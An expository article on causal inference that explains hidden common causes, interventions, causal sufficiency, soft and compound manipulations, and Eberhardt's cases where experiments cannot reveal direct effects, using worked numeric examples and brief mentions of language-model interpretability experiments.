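# Unobserved common causes and the failure of interventions to isolate model behaviour

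## Common causes, interventions and the assumption that none is missing

A common cause is a variable that influences two others, so they vary together though neither affects the other. An infection gives people both a cough and a fever, so the two symptoms tend to occur in the same patients, but suppressing the cough does not bring down the fever. If nobody has measured the common cause, statisticians call it a hidden common cause, or a latent confounder. Hidden common causes are one of the main reasons a correlation is weak evidence that one thing produces another.

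The usual remedy is an experiment: set one variable and see whether the other changes. Doctors do this when they give a drug to some patients and a placebo to others. Researchers who study language models do it when they edit a prompt, rewrite part of a model's reasoning before its answer, or alter the activity inside the network, and then check whether the model behaves differently. The theory of causal models deals with what such a change can show. It began in the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the biologist Sewall Wright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) singles out two later works as particularly influential: a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines's *Causation, Prediction, and Search*.

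### Causal graphs and screening off

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines give the example of striking a match, which directly causes it to light unless the graph includes the heating of the sulphur tip as a variable in between. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables it influences, directly or through other variables. The graphs considered here contain no loops.

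A standard example comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out in full. When the air pressure over a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm often follows. The graph is:

barometer ← air pressure → storm

There is no arrow between the barometer and the storm, since a barometer has no influence on the weather. Falling mercury is still good evidence that a storm is coming, because it is evidence about the air pressure. For someone who already knows the air pressure, the barometer adds nothing:

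P(storm | air pressure, barometer) = P(storm | air pressure)

When air pressure drops, a storm is equally likely whether or not a barometer registers the drop. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach said that the air pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm. In a book published posthumously in 1956, he proposed that whenever two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that screens them off from each other. Bread prices in England and the sea level in Venice are an apparent exception, since both have risen for two centuries with no common process behind them. *Bread prices and sea levels* (Hoffmann-Kolss, 2024) discusses this example, which comes from Elliott Sober, at length. Pairs of entangled quantum particles are another difficult case.

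The causal Markov condition extends screening off to graphs of any size. It holds when each variable, given the values of its parents, is independent of all the variables that are not its descendants. In the weather graph the storm's only parent is the air pressure and the barometer is not a descendant of the storm, so the condition yields the equation above. It also allows the joint probability of all the variables to be written as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents:

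P(air pressure, barometer, storm) = P(air pressure) × P(barometer | air pressure) × P(storm | air pressure)

One reason to believe the Markov condition is a mathematical result. If every variable is a function of its parents plus its own random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent of one another, then the condition must hold. Scheines points out in *An Introduction to Causal Inference* that this result depends on the independence of the disturbances and hardly at all on the form of the function. A hidden common cause would violate that independence by making two disturbances dependent.

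The causal Markov condition implies that some variables are independent, but never that any are dependent. To infer a missing arrow from an independence in the data, a researcher must also assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, and never because effects happen to cancel.

### Seeing and setting

Suppose U is the unrecorded result of a fair coin toss. If U = 1, then X = 1 with probability 0.9 and Y = 1 with probability 0.8. If U = 0, those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. X has no effect on Y, so the graph is X ← U → Y.

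Someone who only watches will find that X is a good predictor of Y. Among the cases with X = 1, the coin came up 1 nine times out of ten, so

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and among the cases with X = 0 the proportions are reversed:

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Conditioning on X means updating on the observation that X has a certain value. This observation is evidence about Y because it is evidence about U, the common cause of X and Y.

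Now suppose that an experimenter sets X to 1, whatever the coin did. This is a hard intervention: it sets X to a value so that none of its usual causes influence it any longer. Pearl's notation for it is do(X=1). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, do(X=1) is not an event in the original probability distribution, in the way that X = 1 is. It marks the move to a new distribution. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines describe how to obtain that distribution from the old one. Before the intervention the joint probability is

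P(U) × P(X | U) × P(Y | U)

and the intervention replaces the middle factor while leaving the other two as they were. In the graph, the arrow from U to X disappears. The value of X now carries no information about the coin, which is still fair, so

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

The same sum gives 0.5 for do(X=0), so the intervention removed the 0.48 difference between the two observed groups. That difference came entirely from the hidden common cause.

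U has not gone away, and it influences Y as strongly as before. What the intervention removes is the influence of U on X, and with it the dependence that U created between X and Y. The arrows that lead out of X stay in place, so if X does have an effect on Y, the intervention will show it. Suppose, for instance, that having X = 1 adds 0.1 to the probability that Y = 1, whatever the value of U:

| Probability that Y = 1 | X = 1 | X = 0 | Difference |
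|---|---|---|---|
| X has no effect, X observed | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| X has no effect, X set | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| X adds 0.1, X observed | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| X adds 0.1, X set | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

An observer would overstate the effect almost sixfold. An experimenter who sets X gets it right, without knowing that U exists.

### Causal sufficiency

Researchers who cannot experiment have to ask whether they have measured every common cause of the variables they study. A graph of smoking, stained fingers and lung cancer must include a gene that both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Scheines notes that the graph can leave out asbestos, because asbestos affects only one of the three variables.

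Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines call a set of variables causally sufficient for a population if and only if every common cause of two or more variables in the set either belongs to the set or has the same value for every member of the population. A common cause, in their sense, must influence each of the two variables by a route that does not pass through the other. If U affects Y only through X, U is a cause of both, but leaving it out does not violate causal sufficiency.

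The clause about constant values is there because a cause that never varies cannot make other things vary together. The same variables can therefore be sufficient for one population and insufficient for another. The book reproduces an example that the statistician Udny Yule gave in 1903. Half of fathers and half of sons have some attribute, as do a tenth of mothers and a tenth of daughters, and the attribute is not inherited. Parent and child are independent in the records of fathers and sons, and also in those of mothers and daughters. But when someone pools the two records in equal parts, 43% of the children of parents with the attribute have it too, compared with 30% of all children, which looks like inheritance. The missing common cause is gender, which is constant within each record but varies in the pooled one.

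The Markov condition depends on sufficiency. If air pressure is left out of the weather graph, the barometer and the storm remain, with no arrow between them. The condition then implies that they are independent, which they are not. A researcher who trusted the condition anyway would have to add an arrow and, as Hoffmann-Kolss observes, might take either variable for a cause of the other. (She goes on to argue that sufficiency is the wrong requirement to place on causal models.) Because the condition can fail in this way, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines do not assume it for sets from which a common cause is missing. One way to draw a correct graph of such a set is to join the two variables with a double-headed arrow, which stands for a hidden common cause.

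Some statisticians use "causal sufficiency" more narrowly. *Causal assumptions*, a chapter of University of Oxford lecture notes, uses it to mean that the measured background variables account for all the non-causal correlation between one treatment and one outcome. The definition above, by contrast, covers every pair of variables in the set.

### Interventional sufficiency

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, propose a different test of whether a set of variables is large enough. They use structural causal models, which have one equation per variable, giving it as a function of its parents and an independent disturbance. A set of variables is interventionally sufficient if some structural causal model of those variables alone correctly predicts how they behave, both when the system is left alone and when someone intervenes.

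In the coin example, X and Y fail this test because all three loop-free models of the two variables are wrong. A model with no arrow wrongly implies that X and Y are independent. A model with an arrow from X to Y, fitted to the observations, predicts that setting X to 1 will make Y = 1 with probability 0.74, when the true probability is 0.5. A model with an arrow from Y to X fails in the same way when someone sets Y.

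Peters and colleagues prove that causally sufficient sets are always interventionally sufficient, but the reverse does not hold. Their counterexample has a hidden variable Z that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. X depends on whether Z is at least 2, and Y depends on X and on whether Z is odd. Z is a common cause of X and Y, so the two are causally insufficient. But written in binary, Z is two independent digits, one affecting only X and the other only Y, so Z creates no dependence between X and Y. An ordinary model with an arrow from X to Y therefore gives the right answer for every observation and every intervention. The arrows alone don't show whether a set is interventionally sufficient, because a graph with the same arrows could also describe the coin example with an effect of X on Y added.

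Cases like Z are exceptions. A missing common cause normally distorts the estimated effect, and can even reverse its direction. In a well-known kidney stone dataset used by Peters and colleagues, patients who received treatment A recovered less often than those who received treatment B, although A is the better treatment. Stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the chance of recovery. After correcting for stone size, a researcher could in principle discover another common cause that reverses the conclusion again, and this could happen any number of times.

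### Why randomised experiments can do without sufficiency

A randomised trial avoids this regress. Education and health insurance ordinarily influence who takes a drug for high blood pressure, but in a trial a coin flip decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a graph in which the treatment no longer has any of its usual parents. This is a hard intervention on the treatment variable.

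The reason it works can be seen from the formula for the effect of setting X when there is a common cause U:

P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = the sum, over each value u of U, of P(U=u) × P(Y=1 | X=x, U=u)

With records of U, a researcher could work out this sum from observations alone. In the coin example, she would compare cases with the same value of U and find that Y = 1 in 80% of those with U = 1 and 20% of those with U = 0, whatever the value of X. Without records of U, she cannot make this comparison, but she can assign X at random. Both groups will then contain the same mixture of U values, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow, so the frequency of Y = 1 in each group estimates the whole sum. This works however many hidden variables U stands for, even if nobody has thought of them.

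Randomised experiments still require causal assumptions. To conclude from a difference between the groups that the drug causes recovery, the experimenter has to assume that the drug and recovery would be independent if the drug had no effect, which is a case of the Markov condition. However, the experimenter does not need a complete list of common causes.

### Where isolation can still fail

A hard intervention on X cuts its link to a hidden common cause, even when nobody knows what the cause is, and so removes the dependence that the cause creates between X and Y. An experiment can still go wrong in three ways. First, the intervention may not be ideal, because it leaves some of X's usual causes at work or changes something else along with X. In Scheines's example, a drug meant to weaken athletes' muscles also lowers their confidence. Second, the experimenter may intervene on the wrong effect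 of the hidden cause, for example by jamming a barometer and expecting falling air pressure to stop bringing storms. Third, the experimenter may draw a conclusion that requires causal sufficiency. For example, they may find that setting X does not change Y and setting Y does not change X, and infer that a naturally occurring X is no evidence about Y. In the coin example this inference is wrong, because a naturally occurring X moves the probability of Y from 0.26 to 0.74.

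## Which dependences an intervention cuts and which it leaves

In the coin example there were three variables, and setting X replaced one factor out of three. The same recipe works for a causal graph of any size, where the joint probability has one factor for each variable given its parents. When an experimenter sets X to x, the factor for X drops out and the other factors stay as they were:

P(all variables | do(X=x)) = the product, over every variable V except X, of P(V | parents of V)

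This formula is the truncated factorisation. It applies to every combination of values in which X = x, and all other combinations have probability zero. If the experimenter randomises X instead of fixing it, a factor giving the randomising device's probabilities replaces the original factor for X, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

An intervention on X removes every arrow that points into X from the graph and leaves all the others. It therefore cuts only the dependence between X and its causes, and any dependence between X and a third variable that arose through those causes.

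This applies equally to causes that nobody has measured. If a double-headed arrow joins X and Y, setting either variable removes the half that points into it, which breaks the connection that arrow represents. But a hidden common cause does prevent a researcher from calculating the result in advance. The factor for Y should include that cause as a parent, and she has no record of it, so she has to do the experiment.

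### Two experiments on two variables

Suppose X and Y are correlated, and exactly one of three explanations is true: X causes Y, Y causes X, or they have a hidden common cause. The truncated factorisation predicts a different pair of experimental results for each:

| Explanation | Graph | Experimenter sets X | Experimenter sets Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X → Y | Y changes | X does not change |
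| Y causes X | X ← Y | Y does not change | X changes |
| Hidden common cause | X ↔ Y | Y does not change | X does not change |

If Y changes when the experimenter sets X, then X causes Y. If Y does not change, either Y causes X or a hidden common cause explains their dependence. A researcher who assumes causal sufficiency will rule out a hidden common cause and conclude that Y causes X, but the experiment alone does not support that conclusion. In the coin example it would be false, since neither variable affects the other. Setting Y would reveal the mistake, because X = 1 would have probability 0.5 whatever value the experimenter gave Y.

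The two experiments together identify the right explanation only if exactly one of the three holds. If X causes Y, the results will match the first row of the table whether or not the two also have a hidden common cause. To tell these cases apart, the researcher also needs to know how X and Y behave when nobody intervenes.

X may still affect Y even if Y does not change when we intervene on X. X might affect Y by two routes that cancel out, which the faithfulness assumption excludes, or the effect might be too small to notice. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) distinguishes hard interventions from strong ones for this reason. A hard intervention cuts X off from its causes, but it is strong only if it produces a change large enough, relative to the noise, for a test on a limited sample to detect.

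Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, report that N − 1 experiments, each randomising one variable, are enough to find the causal graph of N variables, and that in the worst case all of them are necessary. If each experiment can randomise several variables at once, about log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough. Both results assume faithfulness and causal sufficiency, which means that the variables have no unobserved common causes. Hidden common causes can therefore make a series of experiments less informative, even though each hard intervention still cuts all other influences on the variable it randomises.

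### Dependence among the other variables

Suppose the coin U has a third effect, W, which equals 1 with probability 0.9 if U = 1 and 0.1 if U = 0. These are the same probabilities as for X, so W predicts Y exactly as well as X did:

P(Y=1 | W=1) = 0.74 and P(Y=1 | W=0) = 0.26

If an experimenter sets X to 1, neither number changes, because the arrows from U to W and from U to Y remain and W is still evidence about the coin. Similarly, gluing one barometer's needle in place doesn't change how well the other barometers predict storms.

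After a researcher sets X, the correlation between X and Y disappears, but the hidden cause U is still at work. The correlation disappears because X no longer gives any information about U. W and Y still depend on each other through U, and to remove that dependence she would have to set W or Y, or hold U constant.

An intervention can also destroy the evidence a researcher is looking for. Eberhardt and Scheines give the example of a graph in which A causes B, and both cause C. If an experimenter sets C, A and B remain correlated with each other but not with C. The result would be the same if A and B had no influence on C. An experiment on A would separate the two possibilities, since changing A changes C only if A is one of its causes.

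### Direct and indirect effects

Hidden common causes can also cause trouble further along the route from X to Y, where randomising X does not reach them. Suppose a school assigns half of its pupils at random to a homework club (X). Pupils do their homework (M) if they are in the club or if they are keen on the subject (U), and half of all pupils are keen. Everyone has a 10% chance of passing the exam (Y). Doing the homework adds 30 percentage points, and being keen adds another 50. The club has no effect on the exam except through homework, so the graph is:

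X → M → Y, with M ↔ Y

In the club, everyone does the homework and half are keen, so 65% pass. Outside the club, the keen half do their homework and pass 90% of the time, while the others pass 10% of the time, for an overall rate of 50%. The school correctly concludes that the club raises the pass rate by 15 points.

But the school may also want to know whether the club helps in some way other than through homework. Comparing only the pupils who did the homework gives the wrong answer. Among these pupils, 65% of club members pass, compared with 90% of non-members. The club therefore appears to directly lower the pass rate by 25 percentage points, although it has no direct effect.

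The mistake comes from how the school chose the pupils to compare. Outside the club, only keen pupils do the homework. Random assignment made club membership independent of keenness, but selecting pupils by their homework made the two dependent again. Statisticians call M a collider because the arrows from X and U meet there. Conditioning on a collider usually makes its causes dependent.

If the school instead made every pupil do the homework, 65% would pass both inside and outside the club. The difference disappears because the school has now set M as well as X, so homework no longer carries information about keenness. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2025), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions*, discuss this graph and a second one with an extra arrow from X to Y. After a hard intervention on M, X and Y are independent in the first graph and dependent in the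 second. Encouraging homework, for example with a prize, would leave the arrows into M in place and would not distinguish the two graphs.

This is why the philosopher James Woodward defines a direct cause in terms of several interventions at once. Under his definition, which Eberhardt examines in *Direct Cause*, X is a direct cause of Y relative to a set of variables if some possible intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed. The values at which those other variables are held can matter. A full petrol tank makes no difference to whether a car starts if the battery is dead, so an experimenter who held the battery at "dead" would miss the effect of the petrol. Eberhardt also constructs a case in which no combination of hard interventions on the measured variables would reveal a direct effect.

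### Soft interventions

A soft intervention influences X, but X's usual causes still affect it. Eberhardt's example is adding $5,000 to each participant's income. Education still affects how much people earn, so their income after the payment still carries information about their education. In a hard intervention, the experimenter would assign everyone an income regardless of their education, job or savings.

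A soft intervention, as Eberhardt and Scheines define it, also changes the factor for X, but the new factor still depends on the parents of X. The intervention removes no arrows, so the dependence due to a hidden common cause remains, though it may become weaker.

The coin example shows by how much. For each case, the experimenter tosses a second coin to assign X a value, but the assignment takes effect only half the time. In the other half, X comes about in its usual way. X = 1 now has probability 0.7 if U = 1 and 0.3 if U = 0, where before these were 0.9 and 0.1. If X has no effect on Y, someone who compares cases according to the value of X will find

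P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The gap has fallen from 0.48 to 0.24, and a careless researcher would take it for an effect of X.

She can avoid the mistake by comparing cases according to what the second coin assigned, whether or not the assignment took effect. The second coin has nothing to do with U, so both groups contain the same mixture of U values, and Y = 1 has probability 0.5 in each. Here are the results of the two comparisons, with and without an effect of X:

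| Difference in the probability that Y = 1 | Comparing by the value of X | Comparing by the assigned value |
|---|---|---|
| X has no effect | 0.24 | 0 |
| X adds 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Comparing cases by assignment shows an effect only when there is one. It shows half of the true effect because assigning 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that X = 1 by only 0.5. Dividing the measured difference of 0.05 by 0.5 gives the true effect of 0.1, as long as X adds the same amount in every case. Economists use the same reasoning when they look for an "instrumental variable", which affects X and has no other connection to Y.

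A soft intervention is thus better at showing that an effect exists than at measuring it. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) similarly concludes that soft interventions are useful for finding the structure of a graph but less useful for determining causal effects. Even for finding structure, they sometimes need causal sufficiency where hard interventions do not. Eberhardt and Scheines show that soft interventions on both X and Y are enough to establish an arrow from X to Y despite a hidden common cause, but also describe two three-variable graphs, with a hidden common cause for each pair of variables, that soft interventions on all three cannot tell apart.

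Another use of soft interventions depends more heavily on sufficiency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests testing whether X causes Y with a soft intervention on Y instead of X. If X does cause Y, then Y becomes a collider between X and the intervention. X and the intervention are then independent overall but dependent among cases with the same value of Y, a pattern that researchers can look for in the data. However, a hidden common cause of X and Y produces the same pattern, since it also has an arrow into Y. The pattern proves that X causes Y only if researchers have ruled out such a cause.

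Despite these drawbacks, an experimenter might choose a soft intervention because nothing else is feasible. Assigning people's incomes outright would be extremely expensive, and it would be unethical to give anyone too little to live on. Eberhardt and Scheines also cite an argument by the philosopher John Campbell that hard interventions on mental states are impossible. An experimenter can get someone to believe something, but the new belief will still depend on what the person believed before. If it did not, it would be unclear whether this was still the same person. Soft interventions are also efficient because they leave every arrow in place, so an experimenter can apply many at once without destroying evidence. For a causally sufficient set of variables, Eberhardt and Scheines prove that a single experiment of this sort can reveal the whole graph, although it takes more data.

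### Woodward's conditions

The do-operator assumes that something has set X and disturbed nothing else. It does not say how to recognise a real procedure that does this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward lists four conditions that a procedure must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y:

1. The intervention must be the only cause of X. Cash payments fail this test as interventions on income, because people's jobs and savings still affect what they have.
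2. The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. When a doctor gives patients a drug, the treatment may help them recover because they expect it to, even if the drug itself does nothing. Taking the drug will then go along with recovery without causing it.
3. No cause of the intervention may affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Suppose someone sets a barometer's needle by hand, but looks up the air pressure first and chooses a low reading whenever the pressure is low. The needle will still predict storms, because the air pressure now influences it through that person's decision.
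4. The intervention must leave all other causes of Y unchanged, except those that lie on the route from X to Y. The drug that weakens athletes' muscles and also lowers their confidence fails here, if confidence affects how well they perform.

The conditions overlap, since the muscle drug also breaks the rule against routes that bypass X by affecting performance through confidence. But they call for different remedies. Randomising the treatment prevents the barometer problem, because a coin flip does not depend on air pressure or anything else that affects the outcome. To control for the placebo effect, the doctor also needs to give the other group a pill that looks the same, so that expectations affect both groups equally.

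Because the conditions refer to Y, the same procedure can be a good intervention for one outcome and a bad one for another. Handing out pills without a placebo may be a poor way to test whether a drug relieves pain but a good way to test how quickly it enters the blood. To check the conditions, a researcher needs some causal knowledge about what the procedure affects besides X and what affects the procedure. She does not need to know beforehand whether X causes Y, so she can use the experiment to find out.

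A manipulation that changes other variables along with the intended one is a compound treatment, which philosophers often call "fat-handed". Its results can depend on details that appear irrelevant. *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference* (2019) examines this problem with the example of obesity and cancer. Changing X requires acting on one of its causes. If that cause affects Y only through X, every way of bringing about X = x leads to the same probability for Y, P(Y | do(X=x)). If the cause also affects Y directly, two procedures can have identical effects on X and different effects on Y. For instance, if exercise affects cancer risk apart from its effect on weight, the cancer rate among people who reach a certain weight by exercising does not measure the effect of that weight alone. Edits to a language model's prompt can also be compound treatments.

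Compound treatments are particularly troublesome when they are also soft. Comparing cases by assignment works for a soft intervention only if the assignment affects Y solely through X. With a compound treatment, the assignment also affects Y in other ways, and the comparison combines all these effects. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions in psychology are likely to have both faults, and that researchers have no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from them. That may be too pessimistic about the treatment as a whole, because a randomised experiment can still establish whether it works. But the argument is a serious objection to saying which of the changed variables was responsible.

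### Ambiguous manipulations

Sometimes the problem lies in the variable itself. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that people with high cholesterol tend to have heart disease, and who recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. In the example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Total cholesterol is simply a function of the two. It is low when both are low, high when both are high, and medium when one is high and the other low:

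| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In an example from Spirtes and Scheines, a doctor can set a patient's total cholesterol to medium in two ways. Raising HDL and lowering LDL gives a 0.1 probability of heart disease, while lowering HDL and raising LDL gives 0.8. In the population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, and about 48% have heart disease. Setting total cholesterol to medium could therefore greatly reduce the risk or greatly increase it. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when its target value leaves the underlying causes undetermined in this way.

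Observational data would not help the researchers choose. Among people who naturally have medium total cholesterol, about 61% have heart disease, because most of them have low HDL and high LDL. This figure is an average over two very different groups, and neither manipulation would produce it.

A randomised trial would not reveal the problem either. A trial of a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL would show that medium cholesterol is very safe, while a trial of a drug with the opposite effects would show that it is dangerous. Both trials could be perfectly randomised, and nothing in either set of results would suggest that the details of the drug mattered. Spirtes and Scheines think this could explain why some experiments fail to replicate, and why observational and experimental studies sometimes disagree.

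Randomising the drug removes any dependence between the treatment and the patients' other characteristics, so hidden common causes are not the problem here. But total cholesterol is made up of HDL and LDL, and the arrows from them to total cholesterol represent a definition, so no experimenter can break those arrows and set the total while leaving both components alone. Read strictly, Woodward's conditions would rule out every manipulation of total cholesterol with respect to heart disease, because each one must change another cause of heart disease.

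Some variables made up of parts don't have this problem. Spirtes and Scheines change the example so that the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 0.3 for anyone with a medium level. How the doctor achieves that level then makes no difference to heart disease, but the manipulation can still be ambiguous for other outcomes. In both versions of the example, a separate disease affects 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of people with high HDL, so the two ways of reaching medium cholesterol have very different effects on that disease.

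A researcher who suspects an ambiguous manipulation can report the whole range of possible effects (here, 0.1 to 0.8), assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out the manipulation and average the effects, or say that the available information does not settle the question. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report a single number without mentioning that others were possible. Dong, in *well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, proposes a general test: an intervention is well defined if and only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. "The effect of medium cholesterol on heart disease" fails this test before anyone runs an experiment, and the researcher should look for better variables.

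### Comparing what happens with and without intervention

If X causes Y, how can a researcher find out whether a hidden common cause also contributes to their correlation? The two experiments in the earlier table cannot tell her, but she can compare an experiment on X with observations of the undisturbed system. When the only connection between X and Y is an effect of X on Y, it makes no difference whether X reaches a value by itself or an experimenter sets it:

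P(Y | X=x) = P(Y | do(X=x))

Zhou and colleagues call comparing the two probabilities a do-see test. If they differ, some of the dependence between X and Y must come from an open "back-door path", a connection between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Hard interventions on X close all such paths, while observation leaves them open.

In the version of the coin example where X adds 0.1 to the probability of Y, that probability differed between X = 1 and X = 0 by 0.58 in the observed data and by 0.10 in the experiment. The remaining 0.48 comes from the coin. The researcher can work this out without measuring the coin or knowing what it is.

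A gap can also appear without a hidden common cause, if Y causes X. X is then evidence about Y when nobody intervenes, but not when an experimenter sets X. The researcher can check for this by setting Y, or can rule it out if X happened before Y.

The comparison also requires that the people or systems in both sets of data be alike. Eberhardt mentions the correlation between drinking wine and heart disease, which might be due to socioeconomic status. Suppose a researcher compares the rate of heart disease among people who choose to drink wine with the rate among people assigned to drink it in a trial. If the rates differ, the reason may be status, or it may be that the trial recruited older people. A compound treatment can also make the rates differ, for example if the participants assigned to drink wine also ate larger meals.

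The absence of a gap between observation and experiment is weaker evidence, because hidden common causes can cancel out. One might make X and Y rise together while another makes one rise as the other falls. If the two cancelled exactly, a researcher who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that neither existed. Her estimate of the effect of X would still be correct while the two stayed in balance, but if one weakened, the correlation between X and Y would change even though the effect of X had not.

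## Causal structures that experiments on the measured variables cannot tell apart

When an experimenter sets X and observes Y, she sees the effect of X averaged over everything she has not measured. If X raises the probability of Y in some cases and lowers it in others, the average can be zero. Such an effect can remain undetected under every hard intervention on the measured variables, including interventions on several at once.

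### Two models that differ by one arrow

Eberhardt constructed a pair of models to show this. Both have three measured variables, x, y and z, and two hidden ones, u and v, and every variable is either 0 or 1. He calls one model the triangle and the other the chain:

Triangle: x → y → z, with a direct arrow x → z

Chain: x → y → z, with no direct arrow

In both models, u is a hidden common cause of x and z, and v is a hidden common cause of y and z. u and v are independent, with u = 1 in 30% of cases and v = 1 in 40%. The probability that x = 1 is 0.8 if u = 1 and 0.2 if u = 0. The probability that y = 1 is 0.2 if x and v are both 0, and 0.8 otherwise. In the chain, the probability that z = 1 is 0.2 if u, v and y are all 0, and 0.8 otherwise.

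The triangle has the same probabilities except in two situations, both with u, x and y equal to 1. The table shows the probability that z = 1 when an experimenter has set y to 1:

| Hidden variables | Share of cases | Triangle, x set to 1 | Triangle, x set to 0 | Chain, x set to either value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| u = 1, v = 0 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
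| u = 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The experimenter cannot see which row a case belongs to, so she sees only the average. In the triangle, this is

P(z=1 | do(x=1, y=1)) = 0.12 × 0.65 + 0.18 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.80

The probability is also 0.80 in the chain, and it is 0.80 in both models when she sets x to 0. The direct effect of x lowers the probability by 0.15 in 12% of cases and raises it by 0.10 in 18% of cases, so the changes cancel.

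The cancellation requires v to equal 1 in exactly 40% of the cases where u, x and y are all 1. Although v influences y, the probability that y = 1 when x = 1 is 0.8 whatever the value of v, so observing y in these cases gives no evidence about v. The mixture is therefore the same however x and y got their values. If the experimenter sets z, she replaces the only factor in which the models differ. The triangle and the chain therefore have identical joint distributions when nobody intervenes and when she sets any one or two of the three measured variables, so no statistical test on these data could distinguish them.

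An experimenter who could also set the hidden variables could tell the triangle from the chain. With u, v, x and y all set to 1, the probability that z = 1 is 0.65 in the triangle and 0.80 in the chain. Recording v without setting it would also be enough. Among cases with v = 1, setting x and y to 1 makes the probability that z = 1 0.755 in the triangle and 0.80 in the chain. Recording only u would not help, because the two changes cancel among the cases with u = 1.

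The hidden effect can be as large as possible. In a deterministic version of the example, u and v are fair coins. When u = 1 and the experimenter holds y at 1, changing x always changes z, switching it on if v = 1 and off if v = 0. Experiments on x, y and z still give the same results as in a chain where x has no direct effect on z.

### Why the hidden common causes are not to blame

Eberhardt argues that it is a mistake to attribute the problem to u and v, even though the measured variables are not causally sufficient without them. When the experimenter sets both x and y, she cuts the arrows from u to x and from v to y. Each hidden variable then influences only z, so neither is a common cause of anything measured. This means x, y and z are causally sufficient in the same experiment that should reveal the direct arrow.

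Faithfulness fails in that experiment, since x and z are independent although x directly causes z. The usual faithfulness assumption does not rule this out, because it concerns only the distribution without interventions, in which none of the measured variables are independent. To exclude the triangle, a researcher must assume that faithfulness also holds after each intervention.

The effect of x on z in some cases cancels its opposite effect in others. This differs from the textbook failures of faithfulness, where two causal routes cancel, because the direct arrow is the only route from x to z once the experimenter has set x and y. A smaller example of Eberhardt's has one hidden variable, w, which is a fair coin, and two measured variables, s and r. The probability that r = 1 is 0.8 if s and w differ and 0.2 if they are the same, so r = 1 half the time whichever value the experimenter gives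 s. Experiments on s and r therefore can't detect the arrow from s to r, even though w influences only r and so is not a common cause even before anyone intervenes.

This supports his diagnosis, though some unmeasured influence is still necessary. If researchers measured everything that affects z, including random disturbances, nothing would be left to average over. Eberhardt also considers requiring causal sufficiency before the intervention as well as after it. That would exclude the triangle, but it would also exclude much of science, where unmeasured common causes are normal. On Woodward's definition, x is a direct cause of z relative to all five variables but not relative to the three measured ones.

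A soft intervention can distinguish the two models even when no hard intervention can. Suppose the probability that y = 1 is raised from 0.8 to 0.85, but only when x and v are both 1. More than 40% of the cases with x = y = 1 then have v = 1, which upsets the balance. The probability that x, y and z are all 1 becomes 0.24856 in the triangle and 0.24928 in the chain. Detecting so small a difference reliably would take hundreds of thousands of cases, and it is hard to see how anyone could carry out the intervention without knowing about v. A soft intervention on x does not distinguish the models.

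### How likely such cancellations are

The standard reply is that exact cancellations almost never happen. Eberhardt cites a 1995 theorem by Christopher Meek, which says that the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero. This means that if someone chose the probabilities in a causal graph at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact cancellation would be zero. Eberhardt shows that the same holds for the triangle, whose probabilities must satisfy several equations at once.

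However, the theorem covers only exact cancellations, and a researcher with a finite sample cannot distinguish these from near cancellations. Suppose that v = 1 in 41% of cases instead of 40%. Faithfulness now holds, and with y set to 1, changing x from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that z = 1 from 0.80 to 0.79925. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 4.5 million cases in each group. If v = 1 in half of all cases, she would still need about 45,000. In both examples, the direct effect on some cases is as large as before. Near cancellations do not have measure zero, and how common they are depends on the sample size.

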